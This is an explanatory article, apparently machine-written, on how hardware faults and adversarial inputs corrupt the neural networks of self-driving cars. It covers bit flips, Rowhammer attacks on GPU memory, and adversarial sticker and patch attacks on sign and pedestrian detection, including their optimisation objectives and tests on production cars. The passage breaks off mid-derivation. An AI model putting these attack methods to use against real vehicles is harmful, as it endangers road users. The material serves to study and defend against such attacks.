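# Safety of Autonomous Vehicles When Hardware Faults or Adversarial Inputs Corrupt Their Neural Networks

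## How does a self-driving car perceive the road, and how can that go wrong?

In an autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, a computer does some or all of the driving. It uses data from cameras and other sensors to identify what is on the road, then chooses a path and operates the steering, accelerator and brakes. Engineers call the first step perception, and they now build it mostly from deep neural networks (DNNs), layered programs whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers instead of hand-written rules. A DNN can give a wrong answer because the chip running it miscalculates or because someone has altered the scene to mislead it, but it can also make mistakes on an ordinary street when neither has happened. A minority of these errors lead to a collision.

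### From the camera to the brakes

The classic design for a self-driving car is a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists them as sensing, locating the car on a map, perception, predicting what other road users will do in the next few seconds, planning and control. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for a real chain of this kind in a driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility.

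Each camera takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, but the computer starts a new pass only every 100 milliseconds, so about one picture in three is fully processed. A deep neural network first extracts features from each camera's picture separately. A second stage of the network projects those features onto a top-down view of the surroundings and combines them with data from radar and from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. This stage outputs a set of three-dimensional objects, the lanes, and a grid of occupied space. Tracking software links each object to its earlier appearances. A merging step adds the results of some less central networks, including the one for traffic signs, which runs on a different chip. Another network, the planner, uses the combined results to produce a trajectory of 50 points, a tenth of a second apart. A motion controller then converts the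 trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

The processing chain took an average of 296 milliseconds from the camera shutter to the end of planning. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time, before the brakes receive a command.

Some manufacturers have dropped the separate modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, in 2024, replaced the whole chain, from camera images to vehicle controls, with a single network. The Sony Honda computer is a hybrid. A second path leads from the top-down view straight to a trajectory, which the car follows in normal driving, while the modular chain checks it against the route and the traffic rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another compromise. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains its networks jointly but keeps an explicit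 list of objects between them, and separate software checks every trajectory before the car follows it. All these designs process sensor data with the same kind of arithmetic on the same kind of chip, so all of them can suffer the same corruption. Other software can check an explicit object list, but in a single network a wrong intermediate number can pass straight through to the steering.

Companies also use different sensors. Tesla relies on cameras alone. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures three-dimensional shape and radar measures speed, and radar also works through rain, fog and dust. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and a detailed map is another input. These sensors overlap only partly. For example, lidar can detect a flat panel on a post, but a camera is needed to read it.

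Inside the network, each layer does the same simple sum many times over. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

y_j = f(Σ_i W_ij · x_i + b)

Here x stands for the input numbers, W for the weights, b for a constant offset, and f for a simple function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. The result y is an activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights before the car drives, and the network then computes new activations for each picture. Early layers respond to lines and edges, and later ones to shapes. In a network that classifies images, the last layer gives each kind of object a score, and the highest-scoring kind is the network's answer.

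Weights and activations both occupy memory, but for very different lengths of time. The weights stay in the computer's main memory between pictures. Each of the two main chips in the Sony Honda computer has 24 gigabytes of it, shared by the chip's general-purpose processor and its neural-network processor. To be used, the weights move into an accelerator, a circuit built only for this kind of calculation. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated a small accelerator in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*. In their accelerator, separate memories for weights and activations feed a grid of units, each of which multiplies an 8-bit weight by an 8-bit activation. The products add up in 32-bit registers, and a rounding step reduces the total to 8 bits.

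A number can become corrupted at any of these places. A corrupted activation disappears when the next picture arrives, but a corrupted weight in main memory affects every picture until it is reloaded. The network's answer may stay the same or change completely, depending on which bit is wrong.

### Who takes over

The consequences of a perception error depend partly on whether a human is watching. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's common vocabulary, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a human could). Two of these levels matter most here.

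At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while a human driver constantly watches the road and takes over immediately when necessary. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) works this way. The driver is the fallback, the person or system that takes over when the main system can no longer drive safely. A driver who is looking at a phone is still the fallback, because the level defines the driver's role regardless of how well the driver performs it.

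A Level 4 vehicle drives without supervision inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. If something breaks, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, normally a safe stop, without relying on the passenger, who may be asleep. Waymo's taxis operate at this level.

The driver of a Level 2 car also watches the road and can see a red light that the network missed, whatever caused the miss. A Level 4 vehicle has to start its fallback by itself, so some part of it must first detect that something is wrong.

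### Three ways to miss a stop sign

Three identical self-driving cars could miss the same stop sign for different reasons. The sign is a temporary one at some roadworks, too new to be on any map, and the cars approach it on different days. In the first car, a stray particle has flipped a bit in a stored weight, so the score for "stop sign" is too low. The second car's hardware is sound, but someone has put stickers on the sign in a pattern designed to lower the score. Nobody has tampered with the third car or the sign, but the sun is low behind the sign and the training data included few images like it.

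All three planners receive the same input: a list of objects with no stop sign in it. All three plan to drive on.

An investigator can't tell these cases apart from the list alone, but can rerun the saved picture on a healthy computer. If a flipped bit caused the miss, the sign reappears. If stickers or low sun caused it, the sign is missed again, because the computer made no calculation error the first time and the same calculations give the same wrong answer. A remedy for corrupted computation may therefore not help against stickers, and removing the stickers does not fix the problem with low sun.

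Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, group adversarial stickers with dust, raindrops and squashed insects on the lens as examples of one weakness, a lack of robustness to disturbed input. Adversarial inputs differ in that somebody chose them because they make the network fail. The paper also lists weaknesses that appear even when the input is undisturbed. For instance, a network trained on European-looking cities would be less accurate in Asia.

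Besides missed objects, the same paper lists false detections, wrong positions or sizes, answers that arrive too late, and unreliable confidence values as errors. Unreliable confidence values make it harder to use low confidence as an alarm, since modern networks tend to be overconfident and sometimes give a false answer a high score.

### From fault to collision

Engineers use the terms fault, error and hazard for successive stages in how a hardware problem can lead to a crash. A fault is the physical cause, such as a particle strike or a defective transistor. It becomes an error when it changes a value that the software uses. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on training language models on unreliable hardware, defines an error this way, though some authors already call a single wrong bit in a circuit an error. A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to a collision, such as following too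 closely or leaving the lane. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) measures this by subtracting the distance the car needs to stop from the distance it has available. The car is no longer safe once the difference is zero or less.

For the first of the three cars, the flipped bit is the fault and the missing sign is the error. The hazard arises when the car enters the roadworks too fast to stop, and a collision follows only if something is in the way. Each of these steps can occur without leading to the next. For example, a wrong number has no effect if the next calculation multiplies it by zero (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026, *ITHICA*). If the network misses a sign in one picture but finds it in the next, the car may lose only a few metres of braking distance.

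For the stickers and the low sun there is no hardware fault, and the chain begins with the error.

### Silent and detected errors

One of the two kinds of hardware fault, the transient fault or soft error, corrupts data without damaging the chip. Vavelidou and colleagues explain that the usual sources are neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging. Such a particle frees electric charge in the silicon, and if enough of it collects at a transistor, a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, which is called a bit flip. Smaller transistors and lower voltages make bits easier to flip. Flips are also more common at high altitude, because the neutron flux roughly doubles with every thousand metres. Although the hardware is unharmed, the effects can last, since a single flip in a stored weight can affect thousands of pictures.

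A permanent fault is lasting damage or a manufacturing flaw. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) names three origins: defects that slipped through factory testing, weak structures that fail early in use, and ageing. In the simplest case, a point in the circuit sticks at 0 or 1 whatever the input. Other defects slow a signal down, which may cause errors only at certain voltages or clock speeds, so a chip can pass a workshop test and still fail on the road. Ageing deserves more attention in cars than in most electronics because graphics processors (GPUs) in vehicles stay in service much longer than those in consumer devices, as *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management and Control* (2023) points out.

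If a fault does have an effect, the most important question is whether it is detected. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that the computer delivers with no sign of error. A detected uncorrectable error (DUE) is one that the hardware detects but cannot repair. *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (2021) counts program crashes and reboots as DUEs. A crash of the driving software at speed is dangerous, but it can trigger a backup system, whereas an SDC gives no signal that would do so. Researchers find SDCs in the laboratory by comparing the result with that of a fault-free run, which is not available to a car in traffic.

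Operators of large data centres report that roughly one chip in a thousand has a defect that causes silent corruption, according to Vavelidou and colleagues, who analysed 100 defective servers from Google's fleet in detail. Only one server reproduced its errors when a test repeated a single instruction. The others needed longer sequences of instructions, in some cases whole programs. The servers' processors had already passed factory testing. Driving computers use different chips under different conditions, so the defect rate may not be the same, but such defects are probably hard to catch with short tests there too.

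The standard protection for memory is an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that usually let the memory repair one flipped bit per word and detect two. The conventional version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5 percent more storage (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*). Each check bit records whether a particular set of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies its position, and the memory flips it back. If two bits flip, the combination matches no single position, so the memory detects the error but can't correct it (a detected uncorrectable error, or DUE). Three flips can produce the same combination as a single flip elsewhere, and the memory then flips a bit that was correct.

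Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect stored data but do not check the multiplication that follows, so a number can be read correctly from memory and still produce a wrong result. Jha and colleagues therefore assumed in their tests that ECC protected the memory and caches, and injected random hardware faults into the unprotected parts of the processor.

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Mubarik and colleagues calculate that their memory design stays below 10 FIT for soft errors. At 10 FIT, a million cars that each drive an hour a day would have three or four such failures a year. The unit suits faults that strike at random, usually in one car at a time, but not stickers on a sign, whose time and place an attacker chooses, or a weakness in the network itself, which every car with the same software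 shares.

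## What does a flipped bit do inside a neural network?

A flipped bit in a stored weight can make no difference, or it can make the whole network useless. The effect depends largely on how the computer stores numbers, because some bits hold a number's fine detail and others set its size.

### One weight in several formats

Take a weight of 0.5. Most networks learn their weights in floating point, which works like scientific notation in base two. The 32-bit version has one bit for the sign, eight bits for an exponent E, and 23 bits for the mantissa M, which holds the digits. The value is

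(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 2^23)

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent field E is 126 and the mantissa field M is 0. Flipping the last bit of the mantissa turns 0.5 into 0.50000006, and flipping the sign bit turns it into −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit is far more dangerous. In binary, 126 is 01111110, and changing the first 0 to 1 adds 128. E becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

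The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes most weights in a trained network. In numbers of 2 or more, the bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks them almost to zero. Flipping it in a number from 1 up to 2 fills the exponent with ones, a pattern that the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of calculations such as infinity minus infinity.

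Shorter formats save memory and energy. The standard 16-bit floating-point format has only five exponent bits, so the worst flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps eight exponent bits, so the worst flip again produces about 1.7 × 10^38. Fixed-point formats have no exponent, and the number of bits before the point limits how much a flip can change the value.

| Format | Bits after the sign bit | 0.5 with its last bit flipped | 0.5 with its top exponent or integer bit flipped |
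|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 8 exponent, 23 mantissa | 0.50000006 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 16-bit floating point | 5 exponent, 10 mantissa | 0.5005 | 32,768 |
| 32-bit fixed point, wide range | 21 integer, 10 fraction | 0.501 | 1,048,576.5 |
| 32-bit fixed point, narrow range | 5 integer, 26 fraction | 0.50000001 | 16.5 |
| 16-bit fixed point | 5 integer, 10 fraction | 0.501 | 16.5 |

Many accelerators, including the one Jonckers and colleagues simulated, use 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so a single flipped bit can change it by at most half its range.

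### From one huge number to a wrong answer

Suppose the network multiplies the corrupted weight by an activation of 0.6. The product should be 0.3 but is now about 10^38, so the other terms in the layer's sum no longer matter. If the activation is 0, the product is still 0 and the flip does no harm at that position in the image.

A convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, slides a small set of weights called a filter across the whole picture. One corrupted weight can therefore produce huge values throughout that filter's output, whereas an error in an activation starts at a single point.

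Some errors disappear before they reach the network's output, which engineers call masking. If the weight had been −0.5, the flip would have made the sum hugely negative. The activation function ReLU turns negative results into zero, so the next layer would have received a 0, as if the filter had found nothing there. Max pooling keeps only the largest of a few neighbouring activations, so it often discards a value that an error has made too small. But neither operation removes a value that is far too large, because ReLU passes it on unchanged and max pooling selects it over its neighbours.

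Normalisation, which rescales activations, can shrink a huge number. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a group of numbers and divides by their spread. The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 normalises groups of 768. If one of those numbers is a million and the rest are ordinary, the million becomes about 28 and the other 767 all end up close to −0.04. The error is much smaller, but most of the information in the group is lost. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, uses constants from training when the network runs, so it cannot adapt to a sudden huge number.

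If a huge number reaches the last layer, it dominates the scores, and the network picks whichever class has weights that most favour the corrupted activation, almost regardless of the image. This may explain why hardware faults cause stranger mistakes than a network makes by itself. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake in 30 image networks in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*. They counted a mistake as safety-critical if it could make a car react wrongly. For example, a car that mistakes a bus for an albatross may not brake, although it would still brake if it mistook the bus for a cab. About 5% of the networks' ordinary mistakes were safety-critical, compared with up to 40% of those caused by injected faults, which included classifying a man as a mushroom and a baby as a snail.

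### How often a random flip changes the answer

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a system in a test to see how it responds. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues were among the first to do this for modern networks on an accelerator. They simulated the calculating units common to nine accelerator designs and the memories of one published design, Eyeriss. They ran four image-classifying networks on this simulated hardware. Three of them (AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN) choose among 1,000 classes, and the much smaller ConvNet chooses among 10.

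In each run, the researchers flipped one random bit. They did 3,000 runs for every latch (a small storage cell between two steps of a calculation) and 3,000 for every type of buffer (local memory that holds numbers for reuse). They counted a silent data corruption whenever the network's first choice differed from its choice in a fault-free run, even if the flip corrected a mistake.

The position of the bit made the biggest difference. In floating point, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer, and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. In fixed point, only the bits before the binary point mattered.

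The number format also mattered, because it determines how much a flip can change a value. With the wide-range fixed-point format in the table above, 7.19% of the flips in AlexNet's calculations changed its answer, compared with only about 0.03% with the narrow-range format, which has the same number of bits. Li and colleagues put the gap at 240-fold. Li, Hari and colleagues looked back on the study in 2025 in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* and gave the gap as 260-fold. Both formats are fixed-point, with 21 and 5 bits before the point, but the 2025 paper mistakenly describes them as floating-point formats with 21 and 5 exponent bits.

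The 2017 paper's advice is to choose a number format with just enough range for the network, because unused range lets a flipped bit produce a larger error. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, 80% of the wrong values that changed the answer lay outside the range the layer normally produces, while fewer than 10% of the harmless ones did. Range checks use this difference to detect corruption.

The effect of the layer was less predictable. AlexNet and CaffeNet normalise their activations after each of the first two layers, and flips in those layers rarely changed the answer. After a fault in the first layer, the distance between the faulty and correct activations dropped sharply by the end of the second. In NiN and ConvNet, which have no normalisation step, the distance stayed about the same from layer to layer. The last layers of AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet were more sensitive because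 every activation there feeds into every output and little computation follows that could mask an error.

Masking was very common. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, ReLU or pooling removed 84% of the errors before they reached the last layer. Of the errors that reached it, only 5.5% changed the ranking of the classes.

Later studies repeated such tests on other networks. The 2025 retrospective collects their estimates of how likely a single flip is to change a network's output:

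| Network and task | Number format | Flips that changed the output |
|---|---|---|
| NiN, 1,000 image classes | 32-bit / 16-bit floating point | 1.62% / 0.28% |
| AlexNet, 1,000 image classes | 32-bit / 16-bit floating point | 0.38% / 0.32% |
| AlexNet, 1,000 image classes | 8-bit integer | 0.8% |
| GoogleNet / ResNet50, image classes | 8-bit integer | 0.3% / 0.25% |
| ShuffleNet / SqueezeNet, image classes | 8-bit integer | 0.7% / 0.35% |
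| VGG19, image classes | 8-bit integer | 0.15% |
| VGG16, image classes | 32-bit fixed point | 1.04% |
| VGG11, traffic signs | 32-bit fixed point | 0.1% |
| Two driving networks | 32-bit fixed point | 0.12% / 0.09% |

Most of the estimates are between 0.1% and 1%. They are not strictly comparable, because some researchers flipped bits in simulated circuits and others changed individual activations directly. The retrospective also lists a detection model from DriveWorks, NVIDIA's driving software, but gives its probability only as "very low".

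These percentages apply only once a flip has happened, and they are averages over bits that differ greatly in importance. In CaffeNet with the wide-range fixed-point format, flips at the 30th bit changed the answer 26.65% of the time, while flips at many other positions never did.

### Why accelerators exceeded the automotive target

If only one flip in several hundred matters, it may seem odd that Li and colleagues found accelerators too unreliable for cars. The explanation lies in the number of bits on a chip and in how strict the target is. Their formula for the failure rate adds up one term for each part of the chip:

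FIT = Σ (raw flip rate × size of the part × probability that a flip changes the answer)

They estimated the raw rate of bit flips at 20.49 FIT per megabit. The largest shared buffer in their version of Eyeriss holds 784 kilobytes, or about 6.1 megabits, so its bits would flip at about 125 FIT. Only 0.16% of those flips changed AlexNet's answer, which gives an error rate of 0.2 FIT, but 69.7% changed ConvNet's, which gives 87 FIT.

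The study's automotive target is less than 10 FIT for the entire chip, and the accelerator may use only part of that allowance because it takes up only part of the chip. The buffers that hold weights came to about 3 to 4 FIT for the three larger networks, mainly because the chip reads each stored weight many times and spreads the error with each read. With 32-bit floating point, the whole accelerator reached 8.55 FIT, nearly the full allowance for the chip.

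The paper also says that the rates can exceed the standard "by orders of magnitude", but that holds only for ConvNet, a five-layer, ten-class network that no car would rely on. ConvNet's first-layer activations normally stay between about −1.5 and 1.4, so a flip that adds 16 to one of them pushes it far outside its normal range. In AlexNet's first layer, where values reach several hundred, the same change would be relatively small. The calculation also assumes that the buffers have no error-correcting code.

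In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues injected more than 2 million faults for each of three networks into the circuit design of a commercial accelerator. They assumed that error correction protects its memories. All four sizes of the accelerator met the middle levels of automotive safety integrity, but none met the strictest, level D, without added protection. The accelerator was allotted only 0.12 to 0.27 FIT (failures per billion hours of operation) of the chip's total allowance, depending on its size.

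In general, the circuits that decode the weights and direct the flow of data were the most sensitive. The same study found that moving the design from 16-nanometre to 7-nanometre manufacturing lowered the rate of silent errors by a factor of 3.3 on average, because each storage cell collects less of the charge that a particle frees. This complicates the common view that smaller transistors make everything worse.

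### One picture, every picture, or a repeating pattern

A corrupted activation normally affects only one image, unless the network carries information over to the next. But the network uses a flipped weight in main memory on every pass until the computer reloads or repairs it. The Sony Honda computer runs 36,000 passes in an hour of driving.

A corrupted weight may not make the car misread every image, because it matters only when the activations it multiplies are not zero. The car could repeatedly miss one kind of sign and still recognise everything else, which would make the fault hard to notice.

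Flips in the accelerator's own buffers fall between these two cases. In Eyeriss, a flip in a partial sum affects only the next addition, a flip in a stored piece of the image affects one row, and a flip in a buffered weight affects many positions in the image. Li and colleagues found that for AlexNet, 3.17% of flips in the weight buffers changed the answer, compared with 0.06% of flips in the partial sums.

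A permanent fault works differently, since it stays in the circuit and corrupts whatever passes through. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate, fixed single points in its logic at 0 or 1 to mimic such faults, and ran 63 small test programs that add and multiply numbers. The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time and produced about 25,000 silent corruptions, in which the programs wrote 600 million wrong values in total.

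Of the wrong values, 50.7% were zeros, 48.3% were ordinary-looking numbers with some bits flipped, and only 1% were infinity or NaN. Checking only for infinities and NaNs would therefore miss nearly all of these errors. Among the ordinary-looking numbers, fewer than 40% had just one flipped bit. The exponent bits flipped least often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the exponent's simpler circuits.

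Many zeros came from faults in the logic that schedules work. Such a fault can stop a calculation from running, so the memory keeps whatever it held before, which was zero in these tests. In a driving computer that reuses its memory, it might instead hold results from the previous image. Scheduling faults often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, while faults in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted much less.

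The errors also formed patterns. The GPU handles calculations in groups of 32, and wrong values often recurred at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth position because many results pass through the same circuitry. As a result, the network might lose the same features at regular intervals across each camera image.

Li and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time, which is a fair model of a particle strike but a poor one of a worn or defective chip. A permanent fault is less likely to produce a number as large as 10^38, but it can corrupt far more numbers at once. The 2026 tests used simple arithmetic programs, so they did not measure how often such a fault would make a network miss a pedestrian.

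### Evidence from language models

Newer driving systems increasingly use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in six small language models running on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The share of runs that crashed or produced a different text was 21.7% with one flip per run and 85.6% with eight.

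At most of the bit positions tested in transformers, roughly 10% to 33% of flips crashed the program, and only about 1% or fewer silently changed the text. The rate of silent changes is close to the figures for the image networks above, even though Chai and colleagues counted a change in any single word or word fragment. The crashes make transformers look far more fragile than image networks, but the comparison is uneven because these experiments also flipped bits in the numbers that programs use as memory addresses. Li and colleagues left those out, and a wrong address usually crashes the program.

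The top exponent bit was again the exception, and flipping it silently changed the text in 23.4% of runs with GPT-2 and 24.2% with Llama 3.2. Flipping the adjacent sign bit did far less harm. In one case the researchers traced, a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37, and the next multiplications spread the error. Of the 200 silent errors whose causes they examined, 89% came from wrong numbers like this one. The other 11% came from wrong addresses that happened to be valid, so the program read or wrote the wrong data without crashing.

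The sensitive places resembled those in image networks. The researchers measured how often a flip that had corrupted one component's output also changed the final text. The share exceeded 18% for the output layer in the smallest Qwen3 model, was mostly 3% to 6% for the middle parts of the network, and was generally below 2% for layer normalisation. Within each family, the larger model had fewer failures overall, but the first layer became a weak spot in the larger Llama 3.2 model, with an error rate near 30%.

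It is unclear how well these results apply to driving. A language model's wrong word changes the text that follows it, and a planner that builds its path step by step could fail in the same way. A planner that computes all 50 points of a trajectory in one pass does not feed earlier points back in to compute later ones.

### Flips that someone causes on purpose

Most random bit flips are harmless, but an attacker who can choose which bit to flip can pick a harmful one. Certain patterns of memory access can disturb neighbouring memory cells and flip their bits, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to show that Rowhammer works on the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000.

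Flipping a single bit in each of five well-known image networks, the top exponent bit of one selected 16-bit weight, cut accuracy by between 56 and 80 percentage points and left every network below 1%. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. In most of the earlier experiments on image networks, fewer than 1% of random flips changed the answer for a picture, largely because most of them landed on unimportant bits.

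In the experiment, Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run programs on the same card as the victim and that the card's error-correcting code was off. Turning it on would have corrected every flip they observed, but it would also have slowed the card by up to 10% and used 6.25% of its memory.

That protection held for about a year. In August 2026 the same group published a stronger attack called GPUThor. It flipped so many bits that some fell in the same word of memory, as The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports. The error-correcting code detected 387 cases of two flipped bits in one word but could not repair them. In two other cases, three bits in a word flipped, and the code changed the word to a wrong value without raising an alarm. OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, now advises operators to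 keep error correction on but not to treat it as a complete defence.

Both attacks targeted workstation cards, and they most endanger machines that several customers share. A car's computer normally runs only its maker's software, so an attacker would first have to get a program onto it. Error correction still protects stored weights well against random particle strikes, which rarely flip three bits in one word.

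## Can adversarial inputs mislead cars that are on the road today?

Adversarial inputs can mislead cars on the road today, but far less reliably than they mislead the networks that researchers test in laboratories. An adversarial input is a scene, object or signal that someone has altered so that a network misreads it. An attacker can change what a car's sensors pick up with a sticker, a projector or a laser, without getting a program onto the car's computer. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test on production cars. Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect on the road signs that the cars displayed, but the other two worked every time.

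### Why a small change can be enough

Each layer of a network adds up many inputs multiplied by weights. In a sum with 1,000 inputs, where each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, changing every input by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total by only about 0.016, because most of the changes cancel out. Someone who knows the weights can instead raise each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Every change then increases the total, which rises by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5, about 30 times as much.

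This advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and a camera picture contains millions of numbers. A real network has many layers, but for small changes to the picture it behaves much like one long weighted sum. The weights in that sum are given by the gradient, which lists how strongly each pixel raises or lowers a chosen score. An attacker uses the gradient to change the picture, rather than to change the network's own weights as training does.

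In general form, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimise L(F(x + δ), t), with δ no larger than ε

Here x is the original picture, F is the network, t is the answer the attacker wants, L measures how far the network's answer is from t, and ε limits the size of the change. In a hiding attack, which makes a real object or sign go undetected, t is "nothing here". In an appearing attack, t is an object or sign that does not exist. Because the attacker chooses the change to push the network's answer towards t, a network that copes well with random noise can still fail under an attack of the same size.

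Attackers who do not know the weights can use a method called transfer, in which they design the change on a similar network and hope that it also works on the target. They can also query the target repeatedly and keep the changes that help. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues needed about 6,000 queries for each pattern they made this way (*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, 2026). Carmakers keep their networks secret, so Wang and colleagues relied on transfer.

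### From a computer file to a street

In a digital attack, the attacker can slightly alter every pixel of an image. On a street, the attacker usually controls only the surface of one object, which the car sees from changing distances and angles and in varying light. Fine detail blurs at long range, and printers cannot reproduce every colour. Physical attacks therefore tend to use larger, visible changes to a small part of the scene.

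The objective changes accordingly. The attacker now looks for a printed pattern θ that works on average over many ways of seeing it:

minimise E_T[L(F(T(x, θ)), t)] + λ·R(θ)

T is one set of viewing conditions, and E_T is the average over all of them. R penalises patterns that would print badly, such as those with sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Fernandez and colleagues averaged over random shifts in position, brightness and contrast.

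This averaging makes an attack less successful on the images used for tuning. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with written signs meant to misdirect a landing drone. Signs tuned to a single view worked in 84% of cases on that view but in only 48% on new images. Signs tuned to many views worked in 73% of cases on the images used for tuning and 71% on new ones.

In the best-known early demonstration, in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs and made object detectors miss them. This showed that an attack could still work when printed and seen from a moving viewpoint, but the targets were research networks. Wang and colleagues later rebuilt the attack, printed it and tested it outdoors against a network whose weights they knew. Its success rate averaged 57% over all distances, but it hid the sign in every picture taken from 25 to 30 metres away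 and in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres.

A more recent physical test, in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), used a person instead of a sign. Researchers filmed from a moving car as it approached someone holding a printed patch. The detector, a small network called YOLO v4-tiny, found the person with high confidence when the sheet of paper was blank. With the patch, it missed the person continuously for more than two seconds over the last four metres, which means the car was moving at about walking pace. The detector did not control the car.

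### Four production cars on a rooftop

An attack that fools one neural network does not necessarily fool the whole car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail sometimes had no effect on a complete driving system, which includes tracking, planning and control. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how well attacks from the academic literature work against commercial sign recognition systems.

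The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they named five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they had tested. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, including one that could recognise both, which made five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tried three published hiding attacks on each pair and designed each attack on two different research networks, for a total of 30 combinations.

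The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, farther than it could normally detect one, and drove towards it at 5 mph. The researchers repeated every combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the untouched signs in every run.

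| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the production cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 attack | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 attack | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. Each attack worked in all three runs, even though the original papers had reported transfer rates below 50% for both. The attack with the best published record failed in every test, although its inventors had earlier fooled one unnamed commercial model with it. Published success rates therefore did not reliably predict which car would fail. The average of 6.67% also understates the risk to drivers of the vulnerable model.

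Three failures in a row do not prove that an attack never works, since an attack that succeeds 30% of the time would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The low speed probably also made the sign harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the network had many more chances to see the sign. The researchers recorded only what the car displayed, so the results do not show whether any car would have driven through a junction.

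Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is a high estimate because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, including the one they did not test.

### Why one glimpse of a sign can be enough

The researchers suspected that the cars stored the signs they detected. To check, they parked each car, placed a sign in view for one or three seconds and then removed it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four models still reacted as if the sign were there, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds after it disappears, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

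Such a memory makes hiding harder and appearing easier. Suppose that the car has n chances to detect the sign on its approach, and that an attack succeeds at each chance with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed the first time, and the second time, and every time after that, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. The probabilities multiply:

P(hiding succeeds) = p × p × … × p = p^n

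An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every chance. The probability of that is (1 − p)^n, so

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

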